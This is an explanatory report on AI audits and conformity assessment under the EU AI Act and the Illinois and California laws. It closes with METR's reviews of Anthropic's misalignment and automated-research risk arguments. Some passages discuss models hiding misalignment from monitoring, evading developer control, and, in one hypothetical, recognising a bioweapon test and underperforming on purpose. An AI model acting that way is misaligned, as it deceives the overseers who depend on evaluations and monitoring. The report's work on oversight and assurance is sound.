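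One harmonised standard, EN 18286, now covers quality management. CEN and CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) announced it in July. According to Digital Policy Alert's *CEN-CENELEC standard on quality management system for EU AI Act regulatory purposes*, it gained harmonised status on 14 October, when the Commission's decision appeared in the Official Journal. A provider can now follow agreed criteria for its procedures, but it still has none for deciding whether its data are representative.

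The other standards were still in development in October. A list from Luxembourg's Portail Qualité shows drafts on risk management, logging, transparency, human oversight, cybersecurity and bias, and a finished standard on the competence of professional AI ethicists. If the drafts remain late, the Commission can write its own "common specifications", which have a similar legal effect.

Notified bodies are also at an early stage. In March 2026 the Dutch accreditation council accredited DEKRA (2026), a German testing company, to assess systems for remote identification, emotion recognition and biometric categorisation. BSI (2026), the British standards company, received temporary accreditation for the same three kinds of system two weeks later. Accreditation confirms that a company is competent, but a member state must also notify the Commission of the company before it can issue certificates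 under the Act. Neither company mentioned notification in its announcement.

BSI's announcement also advertises a service that tests algorithms and data sets. Testing for a customer is not necessarily consultancy, but a provider that had used the service would probably expect its later assessment to go smoothly. National authorities will have to decide when such testing becomes advice.

For AI in products, the Omnibus relies on the notified bodies that already assess those products. They may also check the AI requirements if a national authority has verified their independence and competence, and they must apply for designation under the AI Act by 28 January 2028. In *Conformity assessment procedures under the AI Act*, Jacobs, Kuch and colleagues (2026) examine how the choice of procedure affects the requirements on the assessor, and find blind spots. An experienced assessor of medical devices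 may know a lot about infection risks but little about skewed training data. The Omnibus addresses this with a list of codes for types of AI, so that a body can be designated for image analysis, for example, but not for generative AI.

### Outside evaluators for general-purpose models

General-purpose models, such as the ones behind ChatGPT and Gemini, do not go through a conformity assessment. Their providers have had separate duties since August 2025. Providers must also test models that pose "systemic risk" and reduce their risks. The Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ calculations. A voluntary code of practice, published in July 2025, explains how providers can meet these duties. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed it, xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta refused to sign.

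Under that chapter, companies must have qualified, independent external evaluators test a model in addition to their own staff. A company can skip the outside tests only if the model is at least as safe as one it has already assessed, or if an early search found no suitable evaluators. The code suggests a public call for evaluators lasting 20 business days. A company that finds nobody must account for the extra uncertainty when deciding whether the risk is acceptable.

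After release, companies must also give an adequate number of outside evaluators free access to the model, including the version with the fewest safety measures and any record of its reasoning. They promise not to retaliate against evaluators who follow the rules. This is close to the safe harbour Longpre and colleagues proposed, and is more than an uninvited tester can expect elsewhere.

The company still selects the evaluators and is the first to judge whether the model is similar enough to an earlier one to skip them. Because so few specialists are available, companies could also often use the exception for those that search for evaluators and find none. The company must give the AI Office the evaluators' reports or explain why there are none, but the public may see only a summary.

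The AI Office can examine a model itself if the company's documents are insufficient or if it needs to investigate a systemic risk, particularly after a warning from its scientific panel. It can appoint independent experts and demand access to the model through an interface or to its source code. If the Commission finds a serious risk, it can restrict the model or have it withdrawn. It can also fine the provider up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. These enforcement powers began in August 2026. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reports that by November the Commission was questioning OpenAI and Anthropic about safety incidents.

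The Omnibus gave the AI Office more powers over the AI systems it supervises. The Office can inspect a company's premises in the EU, copy records, question staff and appoint outside auditors. If a company resists, the Office can impose penalties of up to 5% of average daily turnover for each day of delay. For AI in a very large platform, the starting point under the preamble is the platform's yearly risk assessment and audit. An auditor's disclaimer of opinion under the Digital Services Act could therefore give the Office less to work with.

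No harmonised standards exist for general-purpose models, and by October 2026 the Commission had not requested any. Following the code helps a provider show compliance, but according to the European Parliament briefing, only a harmonised standard creates a legal presumption of compliance. The TÜV-Verband, which represents German testing companies, wants independent bodies to test powerful models before release. Its members would profit from such a rule.

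### Should providers assess themselves?

Self-assessment is cheaper than an outside audit. In its 2021 proposal, the Commission estimated that verifying an average high-risk system, worth about €170,000, would cost €3,000 to €7,500, which a small vendor could probably afford. But the audit of pymetrics cost over $100,000, so an outside check at the Commission's price would be mostly a review of documents. Requiring a thorough outside audit of every hiring tool could drive small vendors out of the market.

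The Act's own argument for limiting outside assessment is capacity. Its preamble says professional certifiers have experience mainly with product safety, so outside assessment should remain limited "at least in an initial phase". Expanding it too quickly could produce long queues, or assessors who know less about the system than the people who built it. The slow start for biometrics, only one of the listed areas, supports this concern.

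Defenders also argue that the risk of liability gives providers a reason to be careful before they sell a system. A provider signs the declaration in its own name and can't blame an assessor for missing something. It also keeps the evidence for ten years and risks a fine if the declaration is false.

How well this works depends on the chance of being caught. Suppose a small vendor has a yearly turnover of €20 million, and the maximum fine is 3% of that, or €600,000. If skipping careful tests for bias would save it €100,000, even the maximum fine would deter it only if it thought the chance of being caught and fined was more than one in six. New York's experience suggests that the chance could be much lower. An order to withdraw the product would cost the vendor more, but an authority would still have to investigate first.

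Private lawsuits will not help much with discrimination. The EU's new product liability rules, which cover software sold from 9 December 2026, provide compensation for injury, damaged property and lost data, but not for a lost job offer. A rejected applicant would have to sue under equality law, usually without knowing how the hiring software scored other applicants.

The main argument against self-assessment is that providers interpret vague criteria in their own favour, often without being dishonest. The team that chose the training data also decides whether the data are "sufficiently representative", while its employer wants to start selling the system. Better standards would reduce that discretion, but they are the part of the system furthest behind.

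Mishcon de Reya's *Article 43* reproduces a clause of the Act that lets the Commission extend outside assessment to hiring and the other listed uses. The Commission must first consider whether notified bodies have enough capacity and how well self-assessment protects people. To judge how well it protects them, someone will have to compare providers' declarations with independent tests. Market surveillance authorities could do this each year for a random sample of registered hiring tools, as the researchers in Gujarat did when they had some of the auditors' measurements repeated.

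## Audits of frontier AI developers in the United States

The EU's voluntary code of practice calls for developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to bring in outside evaluators. Illinois will require the largest frontier developers to hire an auditor every year from 2028. California has passed two laws about AI auditors, but neither requires developers to use one, and Virginia is studying whether to license auditors. No audit under these laws has taken place yet. For now, the best evidence of what an outsider can learn about a frontier developer comes from reviews that a company has agreed to, such as the review of Anthropic that the research organisation METR published in October 2026.

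### Whom the Illinois law covers

Illinois Governor JB Pritzker signed SB 315, an AI safety law, on 6 July 2026. *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026) describes Illinois as the third state to impose safety and reporting duties on large AI developers, after California and New York, and as going further than both by requiring an outside audit. The bill passed the state Senate 52 to 5 and the House 110 to 0 (LegiScan, *IL SB0315*, 2026).

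The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* defines a frontier developer as one that trains a general-purpose model with more than 10²⁶ calculations, ten times the level at which the EU presumes systemic risk. The act requires audits only of "large" frontier developers, which are those that, together with their affiliates, had revenue of more than $500 million in the previous calendar year. A well-funded start-up with little revenue could therefore train one of the world's most powerful models without needing an audit.

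The Act is about catastrophic risk, which it defines as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve at least one of three things:

- the model gives expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
- without meaningful human oversight, the model carries out a cyberattack or does something that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it;
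- the model evades the control of its developer or user.

Biased hiring software, the subject of New York City's law, is far outside this definition.

### What the auditor checks

From 1 January 2028, a large developer must publish and follow a "frontier AI framework", which sets out how it manages catastrophic risk. The framework must describe the developer's approach to ten subjects, including the thresholds for deciding that a model could be dangerous, safeguards, the security of model weights, and the risks of using its own models internally.

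The duty to hire an auditor starts on the same day, or 90 days after a company first qualifies as large, if that is later. The Act sets no deadline for finishing the audit, so the first public report could appear well after that. The auditor checks compliance with the section of the Act that contains the framework rules. That means checking whether the developer:

- wrote a framework that covers all ten subjects, and followed it;
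- reviewed the framework at least once a year, and published a justification for any material change within 30 days;
- published a report on each new or substantially modified model, including summaries of its risk assessments;
- sent the state regular summaries of the risks from internal use;
- avoided materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk.

The compulsory audit does not cover the duty to report serious safety incidents within 72 hours or the protections for whistleblowers, because both are in a different section.

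### The auditor's independence and access

The developer chooses and pays the auditor. Neither may have a financial interest in the other, and the fee may not depend on the result. The Act does not define "financial interest", so it is unclear whether a firm that also sells consulting services to the developer would be disqualified. It also does not limit how many years a developer can keep the same auditor. The auditor must have demonstrated competence, including experience employing or contracting people with expertise in frontier model safety.

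The developer must give the auditor all materials "reasonably necessary" for the audit, including unredacted versions of everything it has published under the Act. It can require the auditor to read them on its premises, and can restrict note-taking and copying. Unlike the EU's Digital Services Act, the Illinois law does not expressly give auditors a right to interview staff or use test environments. Test results clearly count as materials, but an engineer's explanation of why nobody ran a particular test may not.

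### Publication and penalties

The auditor must report whether the developer has "substantially complied", explain any material deviations and recommend improvements. The auditor must also assess the developer's internal controls in detail, including whether the senior staff responsible for them have real power, and disclose the methods, the people involved and any conflicts of interest.

Within 30 days of receiving the report, the developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy, and send the redacted copy to the attorney general and the state's emergency management agency. It may redact material to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, but must describe what kind of material it removed and why, as far as those concerns allow. If the two authorities ask for the report, they are entitled only to a redacted version. A separate clause exempts any unredacted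 copies they hold from public records requests, so legislators apparently expected officials to obtain one sometimes.

The attorney general can sue a developer for failing to have an audit, publish a required document, report an incident, or follow its own framework, or for making a misleading statement. An unfavorable audit report does not itself bring a fine. The maximum penalty is $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. Members of the public cannot sue under the Act.

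These penalties are small for the companies concerned. For a developer just over the revenue threshold, $1 million is 0.2% of yearly revenue, whereas the EU can fine developers up to 3% under the AI Act. Brundage and colleagues estimate that an audit at the second of their four assurance levels also costs about $1 million. Skipping the first audit might therefore cost no more than having a good one, although the company would attract a lot of unwelcome attention.

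A developer can also satisfy the Illinois law by complying with a federal law or guidance document that the state has designated as equivalent. To qualify, the federal rules would have to require independent audits at least roughly as strict as the state's. According to MultiState's *State AI Safety Laws Expand as Illinois Adopts Third-Party Oversight*, OpenAI has endorsed the common approach of the California, New York and Illinois laws as the basis for a national standard, which it calls "reverse federalism". A company that sells in every state would save money if all of them adopted the same law.

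### California regulates auditors, not developers

Governor Gavin Newsom signed California's two laws on 9 September 2026. The first, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), gives the state's Government Operations Agency until 1 January 2028 to publish criteria for "independent verification organisations" (IVOs). These are auditors that the agency designates as having demonstrated expertise in assessing the risks of AI systems. Applicants propose their own benchmarks and methods. To help write the criteria, the agency must convene working groups that include AI safety experts and engineers from competing AI companies.

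Designated IVOs must report every year on their methods and on any changes in governance or funding that affect their independence. They may charge market rates to the companies they assess, as long as the fee doesn't depend on the result. But the law states expressly that no developer has to hire an IVO or undergo an audit.

Under the second law, AB 1405, nobody may offer, sell or conduct a "covered AI audit" from 1 January 2029 without registering with the same agency. CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026) defines this as an audit of the internal controls, processes or systems that a company needs to comply with state law. The statute is narrower than the ban on all unregistered AI audits described in Transparency Coalition's *These three states laid the foundation for third-party audits*. Buolamwini and Gebru, for example, would not have needed to register before testing face-analysis software,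 because they were not checking any company's controls against state law.

To register, an auditor submits contact details, any certifications, a description of its services in up to 500 words and its standard operating procedure, and pays a fee. There is no examination, and the agency must state prominently that registration is not an endorsement.

Independence rules bar registered auditors from auditing their own work or assigning anyone who, in the previous 12 months, had material responsibility at the client for the subject of the audit. Individuals may not negotiate for a job with the client during the audit, but they could do so as soon as it ends. An earlier version of the bill would also have stopped auditors from working for the client for 12 months after the audit.

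The auditor's report must list the limits of the audit, including any important gaps in access. That list would be useful to outsiders, but AB 1405 requires the auditor to give the report only to the client. If an auditor breaks the rules, the agency can remove it from the registry after giving it a chance to fix the problem or contest the removal.

Licensed accountants satisfy the law's rules on reports and independence if they follow their profession's own standards, and the state's accountancy board investigates complaints against them. This avoids duplication, but it also means that a large accounting firm will have to adjust less than a small group of AI specialists.

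Virginia's HB 797 only directs a legislative commission to study the licensing of AI auditors and recommend a law, which the Transparency Coalition expects legislators to consider in early 2027. The coalition describes the three states as laying a "foundation", but it is a campaign group that advised on or testified for bills in Illinois and California.

| Law | What is compulsory | What remains optional | Date |
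|---|---|---|---|
| Illinois SB 315 | A yearly audit of each large frontier developer | Nothing important about the audit itself | From January 2028 |
| California SB 813 | The state must publish criteria for IVOs, and designated IVOs must report yearly | Becoming an IVO, or hiring one | Criteria due by January 2028 |
| California AB 1405 | Auditors must register before checking compliance with state law | Having an audit, unless another law requires it | From January 2029 |
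| Virginia HB 797 | A commission must study licensing | Any licensing system would need a new law | Possible bill in early 2027 |

### Following a framework and having a good one

Suppose a developer promises in its framework to test each model before release on 200 expert-level questions about biological weapons, and to delay the release if the model answers more than 60% correctly. The latest model scores 52%, a vice-president signs the form, and the developer releases the model. An auditor checking compliance would confirm that the test took place before the release, that the score was 52%, and that the right person signed.

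A developer could comply with its framework and still release a dangerous model, so a different auditor might ask whether 60% is a sensible threshold. A model that answers half the questions might already be able to help someone make a weapon, or the questions might test textbook knowledge instead of laboratory skill. The model might also have recognised the test and done badly on purpose.

Illinois requires only the compliance check. The framework must describe the developer's thresholds, but the Act does not say how strict they must be. The auditor's recommendations also address how to ensure compliance. California's IVOs are meant to be able to judge risk, which is closer to the harder task, but developers don't have to hire them. According to an analysis for the California Assembly, an earlier version of SB 813 would have had a new state commission write minimum standards for compliance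 with the law and "advanced safety standards" for developers that substantially exceeded its requirements. The legislature later removed the commission from the bill.

There are good reasons for audits to start with compliance. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026* (2026) notes that it remains very hard to build evaluations that measure what assessors intend, and that people disagree about which risks matter most. An auditor who failed a developer for choosing the wrong threshold would partly be making policy. Checking whether a company kept a written promise takes much less judgement, and many broken promises would be worth knowing about.

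A drawback of auditing developers against their own frameworks is that they choose how precise their promises are. Illinois can fine a developer for breaking its framework, so the developer's lawyers have a reason to replace "more than 60%" with "at a level that causes significant concern". A developer can also change its framework before an audit. Google had no legal duty to explain itself when it deleted its pledges on weapons. An Illinois developer would have to publish the new text and a justification, which is an improvement, but the justification would not have to persuade anyone.

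Brundage and colleagues want auditors to compare a company's practices with industry best practice as well as with its own policies, and to choose their own measures instead of only validating the company's. METR's work on Anthropic gives some idea of how the harder task, looking beyond the company's own policies and measures, works in practice.

### METR's October 2026 review

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), dated August, includes a long argument about misalignment, which here means a model pursuing aims that its developer did not intend. The conclusion was that, as of July 2026, the risk of catastrophic harm from this cause was low. Anthropic supported it with eight main claims, which can be grouped into four steps:

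- the models are unlikely to have strong abilities to act covertly;
- the misalignment that Anthropic knows about should do little harm;
- severe misalignment that Anthropic has not discovered is very unlikely if it affects a model's behaviour generally, and should do little harm if it appears only in particular circumstances;
- if a model did misbehave, monitoring and other safeguards would probably prevent a catastrophe.

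Anthropic judged that safeguards were "likely" to prevent catastrophe from known misalignment, but only "somewhat likely" to do so if a model had a pervasive, undetected fault. The report also includes a review of Anthropic's argument by Claude, the company's own model. Claude may well catch mistakes, but its review cannot settle whether Claude itself is secretly misaligned.

Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) assessed this argument for METR in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. They worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report and called their review "relatively lightweight". The internal version gave them much better information than the public had, but they still relied on Anthropic's account of its own tests.

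Their best guess was that Anthropic was right that the risk was low, but their main reason was different. They relied mostly on the models' limited capabilities and put less weight on Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment", and were not confident that the methods would detect a higher risk. Examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public version also made them think its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

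Jurkovic and colleagues agreed with the conclusion but found the case for it inadequate, a distinction that a simple pass or fail would have hidden. This matters for the next model because, if July's models were safe mainly because they were not capable enough to cause a catastrophe, that reassurance weakens with every improvement. Anthropic acknowledges, among other limitations of its argument, that capabilities and tendencies could change suddenly as models grow and that models might recognize tests more often than it believes.

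METR's earlier *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* examined Anthropic's February 2026 argument that there was very low catastrophic risk from its models automating research. METR again had some non-public material, and concluded that the report did not adequately support that conclusion.

### Who controlled the text

Anthropic had the right to veto the October review and to redact any part of it. Jurkovic and colleagues report that it made no redactions, and that its feedback led only to small wording changes and better methodology, not to different conclusions. A veto can still influence reviewers who expect a company to use it, and readers would not normally hear about a blocked review. The auditors of pymetrics had better terms in 2020, since that company could not edit their findings.

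The terms improved two weeks later. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) covers another part of the August report.

| | October review | November review |
|---|---|---|
| Subject | Misalignment | Automated research and development |
| Material | Anthropic's internal report only | A private version of the report and extensive other non-public data |
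| Anthropic's rights | Veto publication or redact anything | Redact non-public information |
| METR's right to discuss redactions | It reported that there were none | It could disclose whether Anthropic had redacted anything and whether important findings depended on it |

In November METR again agreed that the catastrophic risk was low, but thought it plausible that Anthropic's models had already crossed the company's own early warning threshold. That finding is close to a compliance check. Anthropic had updated its threshold for automated research since its previous risk report. If developers make similar changes in the future, auditors in Illinois who look back over a year may have to decide which version of a framework applied on which day.

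### Where the reviews fall on the assurance scale

Brundage and colleagues describe level 1 of their scale as the peak of current practice in AI and recommend it as a baseline for frontier AI. An auditor at level 2 relies less on the company's statements and looks at more of the organisation.

The October review seems to belong at the bottom of level 1, or just below it. METR could find gaps in Anthropic's argument and compare the public evidence with the withheld examples. But reading one document, however detailed, would not reveal an unreported test or an alarm that staff ignored. METR had much more evidence for the November review, which probably comes closer to level 2, although it too covered one type of risk rather than the whole company.

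The assurance level of the Illinois audit is hard to predict. The audit will cover the whole framework and the developer's internal controls, which fits level 2. But the Act sets no assurance level and requires only "generally accepted auditing standards and best practices", which barely exist for frontier AI. One auditor could spend three weeks reading policies and another six months testing whether staff followed them, and both could report substantial compliance. The state could reduce this problem by requiring each report to give its assurance level on the first page.

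### Are there enough qualified auditors?

Brundage and colleagues think the supply of auditors must grow quickly without quality falling, and propose an accreditation programme with separate endorsements for different specialities. If one organisation lacks the full range of skills, several could work together. Contributors to the paper include staff of METR, Apollo Research and Transluce, which evaluate AI models; the testing company UL Solutions; and the AI Underwriting Company, which insures AI risks. Compulsory audits could bring all five organisations more work or influence. Brundage and colleagues note that contributors do not necessarily endorse everything in the paper.

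BABL AI, which sells audits, supported AB 1405, a California bill to create a public register of AI auditors, according to Werner's *BABL AI Supports California's Groundbreaking AI Auditor Enrollment Bill* (2025). The company has a commercial interest in the bill, because a register would make established auditors easier to find and could discourage careless competitors. In 2025, the Government Operations Agency estimated that an earlier version of the bill would cost between $5 million and $10 million a year, according to the California Senate Committee on Appropriations' *AB 1405* (2025).

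The shortage of specialists may matter less in Illinois than elsewhere. Thousands of employers might need an audit under New York City's hiring law, but very few companies have both a model trained with more than 10²⁶ calculations and $500 million in revenue. The few hundred specialists in early 2026 might be enough for a handful of audits a year. Finding specialists without close ties to the companies will be harder.

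Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, committed the company to giving embedded outside evaluators, such as METR, ongoing access like that of employees. He compared them to the supervisors whom regulators sometimes place inside banks. In the newsletter article *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, SE Gyges (2026) replied that METR was too small and too close to Anthropic, and that Anthropic could take away any authority it had. METR had disclosed that some of its staff had strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it worked in a shared research centre that also hosted some of those employees.

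The objection about authority is strong, because a bank cannot dismiss its supervisor but Anthropic could end a voluntary arrangement. Amodei also has an interest in the comparison, since looking well supervised helps a company win the trust of customers and governments. However, METR's reviews contain criticism that a captured reviewer would probably have left out. A legal right of access, like the one in Illinois, would make such criticism less risky, but the developer could still hire a different reviewer the following year.

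### Should developers pay?

Illinois and California both let developers pay their auditors but prohibit fees that depend on the result. The experiment in Gujarat showed that an auditor who wants to be rehired can be lenient even when the contract doesn't tie the fee to the result. Brundage and colleagues want other sources of payment, as well as standard terms that would stop companies from shopping for a favourable auditor.

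The Transparency Coalition has more faith in reputation as a check on auditors. It compares AI auditors to the large accounting firms, which risk their reputations whenever they approve a company's accounts, and cites the collapse of Arthur Andersen after the Enron scandal. But that risk did not stop Andersen from approving Enron's accounts.

A small market makes the problem worse. If eight developers need audits and four specialist firms share the work equally, each firm has two clients and risks half its audit income by offending one of them. A big accounting firm with hundreds of other clients could more easily afford to lose a developer's audit. But it might be less willing to lose a consulting contract with the same company, so the meaning of "financial interest" in the Illinois law matters a great deal.

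### Legal protection in return for a certificate

The most contested part of California's SB 813 was removed from the bill. According to CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026), early drafts would have let the attorney general designate private bodies to certify AI models. If a certified model then injured someone or damaged property, a court would have presumed that the developer had taken reasonable care unless the injured person proved otherwise. The Office of Senate Floor Analyses' *SB 813* (2026) names Fathom, a non-profit that promotes independent verification, as the source of the bill.

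A presumption like this would protect certified developers in court, which would give developers a reason to volunteer for assessment. Most companies will not pay for a demanding assessment with nothing in return. Developers would gain the most, since the protection could save them far more in court than the certificate cost, while certification bodies would gain paying customers. Those bodies would have been able to withdraw a certificate from a model that no longer met their requirements.

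Developers might have looked for the cheapest certificate that brought the same protection. Each certifier would have written its own requirements, subject to minimum standards, and a strict one would have lost business to its rivals. Victims would have borne the losses from a careless certificate, though they had no say in choosing the certifier.

As a cautious compromise, the enacted law treats an audit that followed one of the identified standards as "relevant to, but not conclusive of" a lawsuit over harm. A developer can show a jury a favorable report, and the plaintiff can point out what the auditor did not examine. This seems fairer to victims while nobody knows how reliable these audits are, but it gives developers little reason to hire an IVO unless customers or insurers demand it.

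### Yearly audits of models that change weekly

METR published its October review about three months after the date Anthropic's conclusion applied to. By then, readers wanted to know about newer models. An annual report could be much further out of date.

Brundage and colleagues propose that audit findings expire automatically when a key assumption no longer holds. For example, a finding might be valid only until the developer releases a more capable model or turns off a particular monitoring system. Auditors would still periodically examine slow-moving subjects such as governance and safety culture. A new release or a serious incident would trigger an extra review, and software would monitor for changes between reviews.

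Illinois requires developers, not auditors, to report on new and substantially modified models, and each developer's framework explains which modifications count as substantial. The yearly audit is better suited to checking procedures, which are likely to change less often than models. Amodei's embedded evaluators could in principle assess models as they change, but Anthropic made that commitment voluntarily, and the state laws don't require its rivals to do the same.

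### Trade secrets and what they hide

Developers need to protect secrets such as model weights, which a thief could copy, and details of dangerous capabilities. Anthropic and others raised concerns while legislators were writing the Illinois bill, and later amendments clarified how auditors must handle proprietary information. Auditors in other industries routinely see confidential information, so secrecy need not prevent an audit. For the most sensitive material, Brundage and colleagues suggest letting only part of the audit team read it on site, or having an AI system summarise it.

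Strict secrecy can interfere with an audit. Illinois lets a developer restrict an auditor's notes and copies, while California's AB 1405 requires a registered auditor to keep the documents that support its results for at least ten years. A firm auditing the same developer under both states' laws might find it hard to comply with both. To address this, the developer could store the evidence in a sealed archive that it cannot alter and that the auditor or a court can reopen.

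The public version of METR's October review left out examples that made Anthropic's monitoring look weaker. Anthropic may have had good reasons for withholding them, but the omission gave readers too favourable an impression. In Illinois, the developer will explain its own redactions. It would be safer to let the auditor tell readers whether the missing material was important to the conclusions, as METR had the right to do in November.
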